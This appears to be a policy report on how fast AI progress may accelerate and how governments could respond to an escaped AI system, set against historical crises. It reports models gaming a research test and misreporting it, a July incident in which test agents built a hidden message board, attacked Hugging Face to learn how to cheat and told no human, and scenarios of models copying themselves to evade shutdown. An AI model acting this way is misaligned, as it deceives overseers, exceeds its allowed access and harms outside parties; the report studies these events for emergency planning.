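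The public cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redacted evidence might strengthen the case for acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

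Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI could do a whole research project unaided (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips to invent a way of improving an already trained model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen this method.

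Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and barely mentioned this in their write-ups, if at all. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training.

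This was one task, and Epoch AI notes that recent models do far better on it than models of a year ago would have. The result is also compatible with METR's, because an assistant that could not do the job alone can still greatly speed up researchers who choose the ideas and check the results. But the full feedback loop requires AI to do the whole job, and a model that exaggerates its findings would introduce many false leads.

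Even so, forecasters have moved towards a faster takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that progress in AI was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They now all expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That would be an extraordinary change within a year or so, and governments should plan for it, but the forecast is still about months rather than days.

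### What a week brings

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. If that doubles every 110 days, it grows by about 4.5 per cent in a week, which would take a 27-hour horizon to a little over 28 hours. Over 30 days it grows by about 21 per cent. At that rate, an assessment of the best model would go out of date over a few months rather than a few days.

To double in 7 days instead of 110, the horizon would have to grow about 16 times as fast. METR found that the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled over a year. In Cotra's simple model, a further sixteenfold speed-up with no extra computing power would require several hundred times as much research labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Copies of a good enough AI researcher might supply that labour, but they would still have to share the same chips for their experiments.

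Capabilities could appear to jump in a single day if a developer had been withholding its progress. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, six months of progress multiplies it by 2^(183/110), or about 3.2. If a company reveals all of that progress on one day, officials will see a threefold jump, even though the company's research never sped up. Anyone who extrapolated from that jump would greatly overestimate the next day's progress.

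### What the time horizon leaves out

A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 27 hours, not that it works alone for 27 hours or that anyone could trust it with such tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the graph measures software engineering.

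Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR also tested them on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, but the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

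AI agents also do worse on ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most inside the company, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The agents monitored training runs well but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks about running models efficiently. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own office.

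Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that extrapolations of METR's graph are badly misleading. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, he calculated a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had measured internally. But he estimated the longer horizon from another benchmark index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. His comparison is better evidence that office work is messy than that METR's trend is false.

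One doubling can represent more progress than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, where each degree represents the same amount of extra heat. If so, whether a model counts as "a big leap" depends partly on the scale used.

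For an emergency planner, the horizon's most serious limitation is that it does not measure danger. A small gain in a model's ability to hide copies of itself could matter more to a government than a doubling of its horizon on software tasks, and it might not show up on METR's graph.

### Months of progress in a day

Disclosure jumps already happen on a modest scale, because companies improve their models continuously but release them one at a time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured time horizon of about 5 hours, while its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. The newer model's horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. An official who looked only on the day of release might have mistaken months of gradual improvement for a sudden jump. The apparent improvement might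 also have been measurement noise.

Companies also have models that they use only internally. Mowshowitz thought that progress was accelerating generally once these were counted, though someone looking only at public models could argue that it had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies run their models with vastly more computing power than customers can afford, so the same model may do more for its developer than for anyone else.

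Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that even a company that publishes a lot can know more than it tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

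The evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and said it based this on what it expected of future models. A government relying on the public documents would have seen the reported status change from "not yet" to "met" within three months, though the underlying estimate barely changed.

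Governments can do more about this kind of jump than about the others. If officials see a company's internal results every month, they learn about six months of progress in six small steps rather than all at once. At the current pace, growth over 90 days, the longest delay Amodei suggested, would be about 76 per cent, so an outsider who heard nothing in that time would be well behind.

### When an old ability has a new effect

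AI's impact can jump without any improvement in the model. For example, a developer that finishes a training run can use the freed chips to run thousands of copies of the new model, or an operator can give an agent access to a payment system. Organisations don't have to restructure before software already connected to the internet can have more impact, so the view that AI is a normal technology, which spreads slowly because organisations take years to change, applies less well here.

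Small improvements can also have large effects when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the attack about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 82 per cent. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which weakens the effect, but a defender who catches one mistake can strengthen it.

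The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a small example. The models could already hack, and that week they had an opportunity to do it outside the test.

A much faster case occurred in financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the Flash Crash. According to the official investigation, a fund manager had started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, even though none of the programs had become more capable that day.

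An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to come back, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Some individual shares still went on to trade for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. The market as a whole did not fall far enough to trigger the wider circuit breakers that regulators had introduced after the 1987 crash.

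### Faster emergencies than this one

The speed of an event matters relative to response time, which is the time a government needs to notice a change, understand it, decide and act. Even a slow event can overwhelm a government that takes too long to respond. If something doubles at a steady rate, dividing the response time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings before the government acts.

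| Emergency | Pace of change | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | Impact within about 30 minutes, or less from a submarine | A few minutes to choose among prepared options | Leaders can respond before impact, but only just |
| Flash Crash | 5 or 6% fall in minutes | Seconds for the automatic halt, nearly five months for the official explanation | The halt was fast enough and the regulators were not |
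| COVID-19 in Britain, March 2020 | Infections doubled about every 3 days | Two weeks, as an illustration | Nearly five doublings, or 25 times as many infections |
| AI time horizon in 2026 | Doubles every 110 days | About ten weeks from the Mythos leak to the order of 2 June | Less than one doubling, or growth of about half |

Britain's scientific advisers at first assumed that infections were doubling every five or six days. At that pace, infections would have grown about sixfold in two weeks, so a seemingly small error in the doubling time meant there were four times as many infections as expected. Their data was also out of date, because people ill enough to go to hospital had caught the virus a week or more earlier.

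Officials who watch only released models have the same problem. If the best unreleased model is six months ahead and the government takes ten weeks to act, the time horizon will by then be nearly five times that of the models officials could see. Most of that growth comes from the six months of secrecy. If a takeoff doubled the time horizon every week, it would grow roughly a thousandfold in those ten weeks. Present procedures would be useless against that, which is a good reason to watch the pace of research inside the companies.

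Speed alone would not make an AI emergency unprecedented, because missiles and trading programs already leave people far less time than anything yet measured in AI. Governments prepared for missile attacks by doing most of their planning in advance. They built warning systems, wrote down options, and put some of their own missiles on submarines that could survive an attack, so that leaders would not have to decide before the first warhead landed. Stock exchanges pause trading automatically, which gives people time to decide what to do next.

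These solutions required knowing in advance what kind of event to expect and what to measure. After 2010, American regulators added trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly, and they later lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015, the pauses for individual shares took effect almost 1,300 times and made some funds harder to price, so a trigger can cause problems even when it relies on something measured well.

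Gruetzemacher's proposal to copy these halts for AI needs an equally clear trigger. Market halts rely on prices that everyone can see, but there is no agreed measure of how capable a model is, let alone how dangerous. A developer can still set automatic limits on things it can count, such as the volume of data leaving its network or the number of agents running at once. A limit on outgoing data could halt a transfer of a model's weights within seconds, and would work equally well whether the model had become dangerous that morning or six months before.

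## What changes if the adversary is an AI system and not a state?

A government in a crisis with another state can threaten it, make it an offer and expect an answer. Officials could rely much less on these methods with an escaped AI system, and they might not even know whether an AI system had caused the damage. But they could still bargain with the companies and governments whose computers it was using.

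### How Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy spent most of the following week debating in secret whether to bomb them, invade the island or try something milder. On 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" to stop weapons shipments. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

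Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that making an opponent give something up is different from taking it by force. The opponent has to expect to be worse off if it holds out and safe if it gives in, since otherwise it may as well fight. The quarantine met both conditions. Soviet ships could avoid a clash by turning round, and Khrushchev knew that harsher measures might follow if he did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, which the quarantine could not remove.

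Kennedy also knew who his opponent was. In his speech he said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. This meant nobody would have to work out who had ordered a launch, and it gave Moscow a strong reason to keep tight control of the missiles.

In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev and Kennedy each had a country to lose. On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev offered in a private letter to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the Americans promised not to invade. The next day Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. The two men could trade because both wanted to avoid a nuclear war more than they wanted to keep their missiles in place.

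Kennedy and Khrushchev could also answer each other and keep their promises. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter. On the evening of 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept this secret. American pilots then watched Soviet crews dismantle the Cuban sites, and Soviet ships carried the missiles home uncovered on deck so that the pilots could count them. The American missiles had left Turkey by the end of April 1963. Khrushchev's first letter had taken about half a day to reach Washington in full, which was one reason the two governments set up a direct line that summer.

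During the Cuban Missile Crisis, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The same day, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy decided not to retaliate for the lost plane, and Khrushchev was able to order his officers to hold their fire.

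The political scientist Graham Allison used such episodes in *Essence of Decision* (1971) to warn against treating a government as one rational person. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but left the sites without camouflage. Allison attributed this to construction crews following the routine they used at home, where they had no need to hide. When the tougher second letter arrived, Kennedy's advisers wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. So even in 1962 it was uncertain who could speak for the other side, but Moscow had a chain of command, and orders sent down it were mostly carried out.

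### An opponent without territory

The model that copied itself onto rented computers has no cities or population for anyone to threaten. The hardware belongs to a cloud company, and other customers may be using computers in the same building. Destroying one copy does the model little harm if others are still running elsewhere.

An AI adversary may still have something to lose. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot reach the goal otherwise. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a model runs away because designing its own successor seems too risky, since the successor might not share its goals. Such a model would have reason to avoid both deletion and replacement, and a government could in principle threaten it with either.

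Schelling's bargain also requires a credible promise to spare an adversary that complies, which is hard to make to an AI system. Officials would want to shut the model down whether or not it cooperated, and a capable model would presumably predict this. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a threat of punishment adds little when the AI system already expects people to switch it off. Kennedy could let Khrushchev stay in power in Moscow. It is much harder to imagine a minister promising an escaped model that it can keep running, and even harder to imagine the model believing that promise.

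Copies of an AI system might be better than human officers at keeping a bargain in one respect. Because they share the same weights, a copy that accepts an offer has some reason to expect the others to accept it too, even without contacting them. But copies given different instructions or information can behave differently, and officials would have no photographs of dismantled sites to confirm that the copies had kept the bargain.

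The government would also have less control over its own side. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the ships and bombers belonged to the state. In an AI emergency, cloud companies, rival developers and security firms would all act on their own, some with automated tools, and one of them could easily break a truce that officials were trying to arrange.

### Germs, worms and terrorist groups

Governments have plenty of experience with opponents that are not states. The table compares some of them with an escaped model on the features that matter for bargaining.

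| Opponent | Copies itself | Plans | Has something to threaten | Can make a binding deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union in 1962 | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Terrorist group | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes, but factions may break away |
| Pathogen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Computer worm | Yes | Only through its authors | Only its authors do | Only its authors can |
| Escaped AI model | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

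Health officials cannot negotiate with a virus, so they find out how it spreads and block transmission. Engineers stopped the Morris worm the same way in 1988. A pathogen can evolve resistance to a drug, but it does not notice efforts to stop it and change its behaviour in response.

Computer worms are harder to fight when their authors respond to the defenses. Conficker, which began infecting Windows computers in late 2008, checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions. Defenders began registering those addresses first, so the authors released a version that picked from 50,000 a day. A capable model might make such changes by itself, and there would be no author to arrest.

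Terrorist groups plan, and governments have both threatened and negotiated with them. In April 1998, after years of secret and then open talks, Britain reached the Good Friday Agreement with parties that included the political wing of the IRA. Four months later the Real IRA, a splinter group that rejected the settlement, killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh. The agreement survived, partly because the IRA's leaders had kept the support of most of their members and the splinter group stayed small. A human splinter group needs time to recruit and train people, but a copy of an AI model that rejected a deal could start more copies within minutes if it had the hardware, so a small AI faction might not stay small.

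An escaped model could therefore both spread and plan, two problems that governments have mostly faced separately. Isolation and patching work against things that spread, but less well if the thing can observe the response. Governments can use infiltration, arrests and talks against groups that plan, but these methods rely on the group having a limited number of members.

### What 1,200 agents did in July

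The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far of how a large group of AI agents behaves when nobody is directing it. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

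OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

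The attack began with login details that an agent found on the internet on 10 July. It became a serious intrusion the next day and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Most had already stopped, because a large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use.

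OpenAI missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The people leading the response did not know about the message board. They fixed the flaws they had found, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had built a new board.

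Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection four days later, after an alert about agents breaking into more of its own research systems. CNAS had attributed that discovery to Hugging Face's announcement, whereas OpenAI attributes it to its own monitoring.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. METR gives a slightly different explanation, in which many agents already had the data they were supposed to capture but had obtained it in a forbidden way. They expected the program that marked their work to notice, so they looked for information about it. METR had an AI system sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as hoping to learn about the marking program or gain access to it, 89 as wanting solutions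 or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

The agents were worried about a check that the marking program did not make, so they could have passed at once by handing in what they had. The expected penalty influenced them, so in a sense they could be deterred, but it did not make them stop cheating. They attacked another company, hoping to learn how to cheat without getting caught.

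Threatening a single agent with shutdown would probably have achieved little. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help others. Most of the volunteers METR describes had little time left or thought they had already failed, so they may have had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget needed some persuading.

It is also unclear who could have made a promise on the group's behalf. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents often obeyed requests to wait. But OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. When the main coordinators of the attack stopped running on 12 July, some of the remaining agents carried on.

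Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or possibly unethical, but nearly all continued. One refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Agents did, however, pay attention to one another's objections. When one asked the message board whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. A well-placed message from a person might have had a similar effect, but nobody tried because the people looking for the attackers didn't know the board existed.

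METR's investigation has important limits. The team had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, and these excluded the first message boards in May and most of the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The researchers could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any removals that were important to the conclusions. There was far too much material to read, so METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although this model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have caught them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments.

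A thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved and to search its training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even a perfect inquiry would not settle how far the July incident applies to a worse emergency. These agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found little sign that they were trying to hide from people. A model trying to stay free might be much more careful, and might also have a clearer idea of what it would accept in exchange for stopping.

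### Stopping a rogue AI by force

If officials cannot bargain with an AI system that has spread around the world, they might try to destroy it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might attempt this alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system.

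Vermeer concluded that none of three options for fighting a rogue AI system was likely to be reliable. High-altitude nuclear explosions might ruin power grids but leave well-shielded computers intact. The internet has too many separate routes for anyone to close them all, and society depends on it. Programs built to hunt down the AI are speculative and could themselves get out of control. He advises coordinating with others before a crisis and, above all, preventing such a situation from arising.

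He studied only an extreme case, in which a rogue AI is everywhere and threatens the survival of the government or of large numbers of people. He did not study more local measures, such as cutting off particular data centres, or attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. His pessimism therefore does not apply to the model on rented computers in its first few days, when there may be only one building to deal with.

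The nuclear option would also involve other states. Russia or China could not tell such explosions from the start of a nuclear attack unless Washington had explained its intentions and they believed the explanation. An American president would therefore need to reach an understanding with a rival nuclear state, the kind of opponent Kennedy faced, before using nuclear weapons against an AI system.

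### The case for trading with AI systems

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think people and AI systems could live peacefully if the law gave the AI systems something to gain from peace. They mean future systems that can do most valuable work as well as people, can plan, and have goals that people did not intend. Today such a system would be its developer's property. If the developer discovered those goals, it would want to switch the system off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist.

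They call the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace to a fight. In each pair of illustrative numbers below, the first is the outcome's value to people and the second is its value to the AI system.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

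If people keep the peace, the AI system gets 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by not fighting back. The AI system therefore attacks in either case, and people do too, for the same reasons.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. Humans and AI systems could then trade, for instance computing power for a cancer treatment. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce, and an attack would end all future trade. If years of trade were worth 5 to each side, lasting peace would be worth 8 to the AI system, more than the 5 it could get from a surprise attack.

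But even with trade, there is still reason to attack if the other side is about to. With these numbers, the AI system does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the chance that people will do the same is more than one in four. If trade is worth only 3, the chance has to be more than one in two. Once officials order a shutdown during an emergency, that chance is close to zero. Trading rights might make such an emergency less likely, but by this reasoning they would do little to end one.

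The argument has several limits. A contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other would be worthless, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. A simple right not to be switched off would not work either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful. The argument applies to systems of moderate power, because people can switch off weaker ones and much stronger ones may not need to trade, although human work will probably keep some value for longer than many people assume.

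They note that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which are also powerful and whose interests do not always match the public's. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they add nation-states as another example. But a corporation has registered owners, a bank account and directors whom a court can summon. If a model that owns property makes a thousand copies of itself, a judge would have to decide which copies own the property and which are bound by the model's contract. Paying a system with unknown goals in computing power might also be dangerous, because it would make the system stronger.

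The events of July offer little support for the idea that gains from trade would restrain present-day agents. METR saw only a few explicit exchanges of favours on the message board. Agents mostly gave their discoveries away, and did not seem to hold back so they could profit from others' work. This may reflect how copies of one model treat each other more than how AI systems would treat people. But it suggests that officials should find out what a particular system responds to before assuming it will bargain like a business.

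### Working out whether an AI did it

Officials have to know who caused the damage before they can threaten or trade with anyone. When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it could tell that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or one that anybody could download. For the next five days, the public could not know whether the attacker was a criminal group, a foreign government or, as it turned out, another American company running a test. A government that felt obliged to retaliate in that time could have chosen the wrong target.

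The details took longer to establish, even though the two companies were cooperating. Hugging Face was still correcting its account on 30 July, when it said that an unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems involved, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Attribution also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue AI agents.

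In November people made the opposite mistake and suspected an attack where there was probably none. Microsoft's email and other services failed for hours on Friday the 13th, and that weekend the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all flights in the United States for several hours. On Monday a technical problem at JPMorgan Chase made it hard for thousands of people to reach their bank accounts, and the bank denied that it had suffered a cyberattack (Bussewitz and Sweet, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, 2026). The NSA's internal network for classified messages also went down. On Tuesday Fortune wrote in a headline that the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

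Officials said it was not a coordinated attack. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters he was 98 per cent certain of this and blamed new technology running on very old computer systems. According to a Washington Sun report cited in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), bank executives and the NSA told Congress that AI models had been finding security flaws faster than engineers could safely repair them, and that hurried repairs had brought systems down. Bank of America alone had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos (Forlini, *AI is driving a wave of system patches*, 2026).

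Banks have an obvious motive to blame botched repairs rather than a break-in. But the NSA gave the same explanation, and the office of Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched repairs were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Warner's office may have relied on the same briefings. The evidence is thinner for Microsoft and the FAA, for which Bussewitz and Sweet gave no cause.

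A simple calculation shows why officials should have been slow to suspect an AI attack. Suppose that such attacks cause 1 per cent of large outages, and that officials find evidence that appears in 80 per cent of outages caused by attacks and 20 per cent of the rest. Of 10,000 large outages, attacks would cause 100, and 80 of those would show the evidence. So would 1,980 of the other 9,900. The chance that an AI attack caused this outage is therefore 80 in 2,060, or about 4 per cent.

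A second piece of evidence just as strong would raise the chance to about 14 per cent, and a third to about 39 per cent. This holds only if each piece gives officials new information. If several institutions fail in one week because they were all rushing to repair the same kinds of flaw, their failures share an innocent cause, and the later ones add little to the evidence.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which is the share of large outages caused by AI attacks. Nobody knows that share. If it were 10 per cent, the same evidence would put the chance at about 31 per cent. It would be reasonable to use a higher starting figure after July than before, and an even higher one during a takeoff.

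A 4 per cent chance of an AI attack still justifies some action. A measure that would certainly stop an attack is worth taking if the attack would do more than about 25 times as much harm as the measure. Asking developers to look for missing copies and telling companies to preserve their records would easily meet that test. Cutting the banks off from the internet would meet it only if officials expected an enormous disaster.

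### The company or state behind the model

Most AI systems have an owner, which makes the contrast with 1962 much less sharp. OpenAI has customers, investors and a reputation to protect. Once it knew what had happened, it stopped the tests, locked away the research model, delayed some training and helped Hugging Face investigate, without a government having to threaten it. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them without their agreement.

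If a state had deliberately released an AI system against its enemies, most of the lessons of the Cold War would apply, because its leaders could call off the attack and would have a country to lose. If the state had released the system by accident, its leaders would probably want it stopped as much as anyone else, though they might be afraid to admit what had happened.

Bargaining with an AI system's owner helps less when the owner has lost control of it. If copies of the model are running on rented computers, its developer can help to recognise them, but only the cloud company can switch them off, and only while they stay on its machines. If anyone can download the model, there may be thousands of users and no single company that can stop them all.

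Governments could copy Kennedy's warning and announce that they will hold each state responsible for any attack by an AI system developed on its territory. This would simplify attribution and give states a good reason to supervise their developers. But Kennedy's threat made sense because Moscow could keep its missiles from firing. A government that has lost control of a model cannot call it back, and punishing that government could start a war over an accident. Other states would do better to demand what it can still provide, such as the model's test results and access to the data centres where copies are running.

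## What if the advisers are AI systems too?

Governments have received false alarms from machines before. In 1979 an American computer system reported a Soviet nuclear attack, and in 1983 a Soviet system reported an American one. People recognised both warnings as false within minutes, because they could check other instruments and knew roughly what a real attack would look like. A minister taking advice from an AI system would often have no independent way to check it and no rough idea of what a real emergency would look like.

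### Two false alarms

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive launch of Soviet missiles. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without him on board. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by phone that 250 missiles were coming, and in a second call that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he heard in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

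Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to Carter in a memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. Two other command centres received data directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute. A conference of duty officers dismissed the warning in under six minutes.

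Brown had an interest in presenting this as a success, but another release from the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway". In June 1980, a failed 46-cent chip caused more false alarms when it replaced zeros with 2s in messages about the number of missiles launched, and bomber crews started their engines. One remedy, according to a document in the Archive, was a standing telephone connection between the command centres, so that people could override false computer messages.

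Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false, mainly because he thought the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. His superiors investigated him afterwards, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system the military had rushed into service. Officials who overrule a machine may therefore be blamed even when they are right.

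### Would the same checks work on an AI adviser?

The officers in both cases could check a second instrument that worked differently from the first. An AI adviser mostly interprets evidence that others have gathered, so officials could check its advice by looking at that evidence themselves. If a model had copied itself onto rented computers, for example, they could ask the cloud company directly whether an account was still running. They would lose this check if they saw the company's reports only in the same AI adviser's summary. Some advice could not be checked in advance, such as a prediction that closing one account would make the remaining copies hide better.

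Petrov also knew something about how his equipment failed, and Chatham House attributes his "gut feeling" partly to experience with an unreliable warning system. Engineers can find and fix specific faults in such systems. In 1960 a radar in Greenland registered echoes from the moon as missiles. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one satellite would always have a glare-free view.

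It is harder to learn where a language model will go wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. For the better models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. Officials who caught such an adviser in a mistake would therefore learn little about where it would make the next one.

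Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm is the hardest to replace. Soviet officers had thought about nuclear attacks for decades, so he had a firm idea of what one would look like. Nobody has a similarly firm idea of how many copies an escaped model would make or what it would do first. Officials might have to ask the AI adviser what to expect. Unlike Petrov's satellite system, the adviser could also argue for its conclusion. An AI adviser might have given Petrov a plausible explanation of why five missiles were only the first wave.

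People can also be wrong to trust their own judgement over the machine's. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Four problems with different remedies

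An AI adviser may simply make a mistake, which officials can handle as they would any other adviser's, by checking the evidence and asking someone else. The other three problems are harder to detect because the advice may be wrong in a way that serves someone's interests.

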